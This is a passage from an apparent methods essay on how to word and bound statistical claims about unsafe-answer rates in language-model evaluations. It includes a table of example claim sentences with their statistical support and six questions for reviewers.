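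Barnett and Thiergart conclude that, for now, if developers can't justify the assumptions behind an evaluation, nobody should infer anything from it beyond the specific tests. That is too strict for a paper with explicit bounds, because the range from 10.9 to 73.4 is an inference beyond the tests and needs almost no justification. The rule is sensible for anyone who wants to call a future system safe.

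### Wording the claims

*Constraints on Generality (COG)*, a proposal from psychology, calls for every empirical paper to identify and justify its target population, because readers otherwise assume the broadest possible generalisation. SPSP's *Guidelines and examples for writing an effective constraints on generality section* adds that researchers should say how they expect the findings to vary and acknowledge that later work may discover other limits. Researchers studying language models can include much of this information in the sentence that reports the result.

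| The claim is about | A sentence for the paper | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| One language model | "A's first language model gave unsafe answers 40 per cent of the time (38.6 to 41.4)." | Measurement error |
| The tested set | "These twelve averaged 29 per cent (28.6 to 29.4) and ranged from 10 to 48." | Measurement error |
| A list, with a hand-picked sample | "All 32 average between 22.75 and 35.25 per cent if the untested ones average within 10 points of the tested ones, and between 10.9 and 73.4 with no such limit." | Bounds |
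| A list, with a random sample | "We drew three language models by lot from each developer's eight. The 32 average an estimated 29 per cent (standard error 0.91)." | The lottery |
| A treatment | "Fine-tuning lowered the average rate of these eight checkpoints by an estimated 12 points (standard error 6.9)." | Random assignment |
| One training recipe | "Over random seeds, this recipe averages an estimated 40 per cent (standard error 1.0)." | Five retrained language models |
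| What these four developers release | "If their tested products are typical of each developer, the average is about 29 per cent (standard error 1.15)." | Exchangeability within developers |
| Developers in general | "If these four are like a random sample of developers, the average is 29 per cent (8.5 to 49.5)." | Exchangeability between developers |
| Later releases | "We predict that the next four will average between 20 and 40 per cent, and will test them." | Nothing yet |

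The abstract should use the same sentence as the results section, and not a claim such as "Language models give unsafe answers 29 per cent of the time", which matches no row of the table.

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) suggests three things for reviewers to check first: whether the target is clearly defined, whether the measurements support it, and which assumptions exclude other interpretations. For an average over language models, these checks lead to six questions.

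1. Which language models does the claim cover, and on what date?
2. How did the researcher choose the ones she tested, and which eligible ones did she leave out?
3. What would have to vary from one repetition to the next for the average to move by the reported standard error?
4. How many separate developers or base models are in the study, and what is the average without each of them?
5. How different would the untested language models have to be to overturn the main conclusion?
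6. If the claim extends to future releases, which result would prove it wrong?
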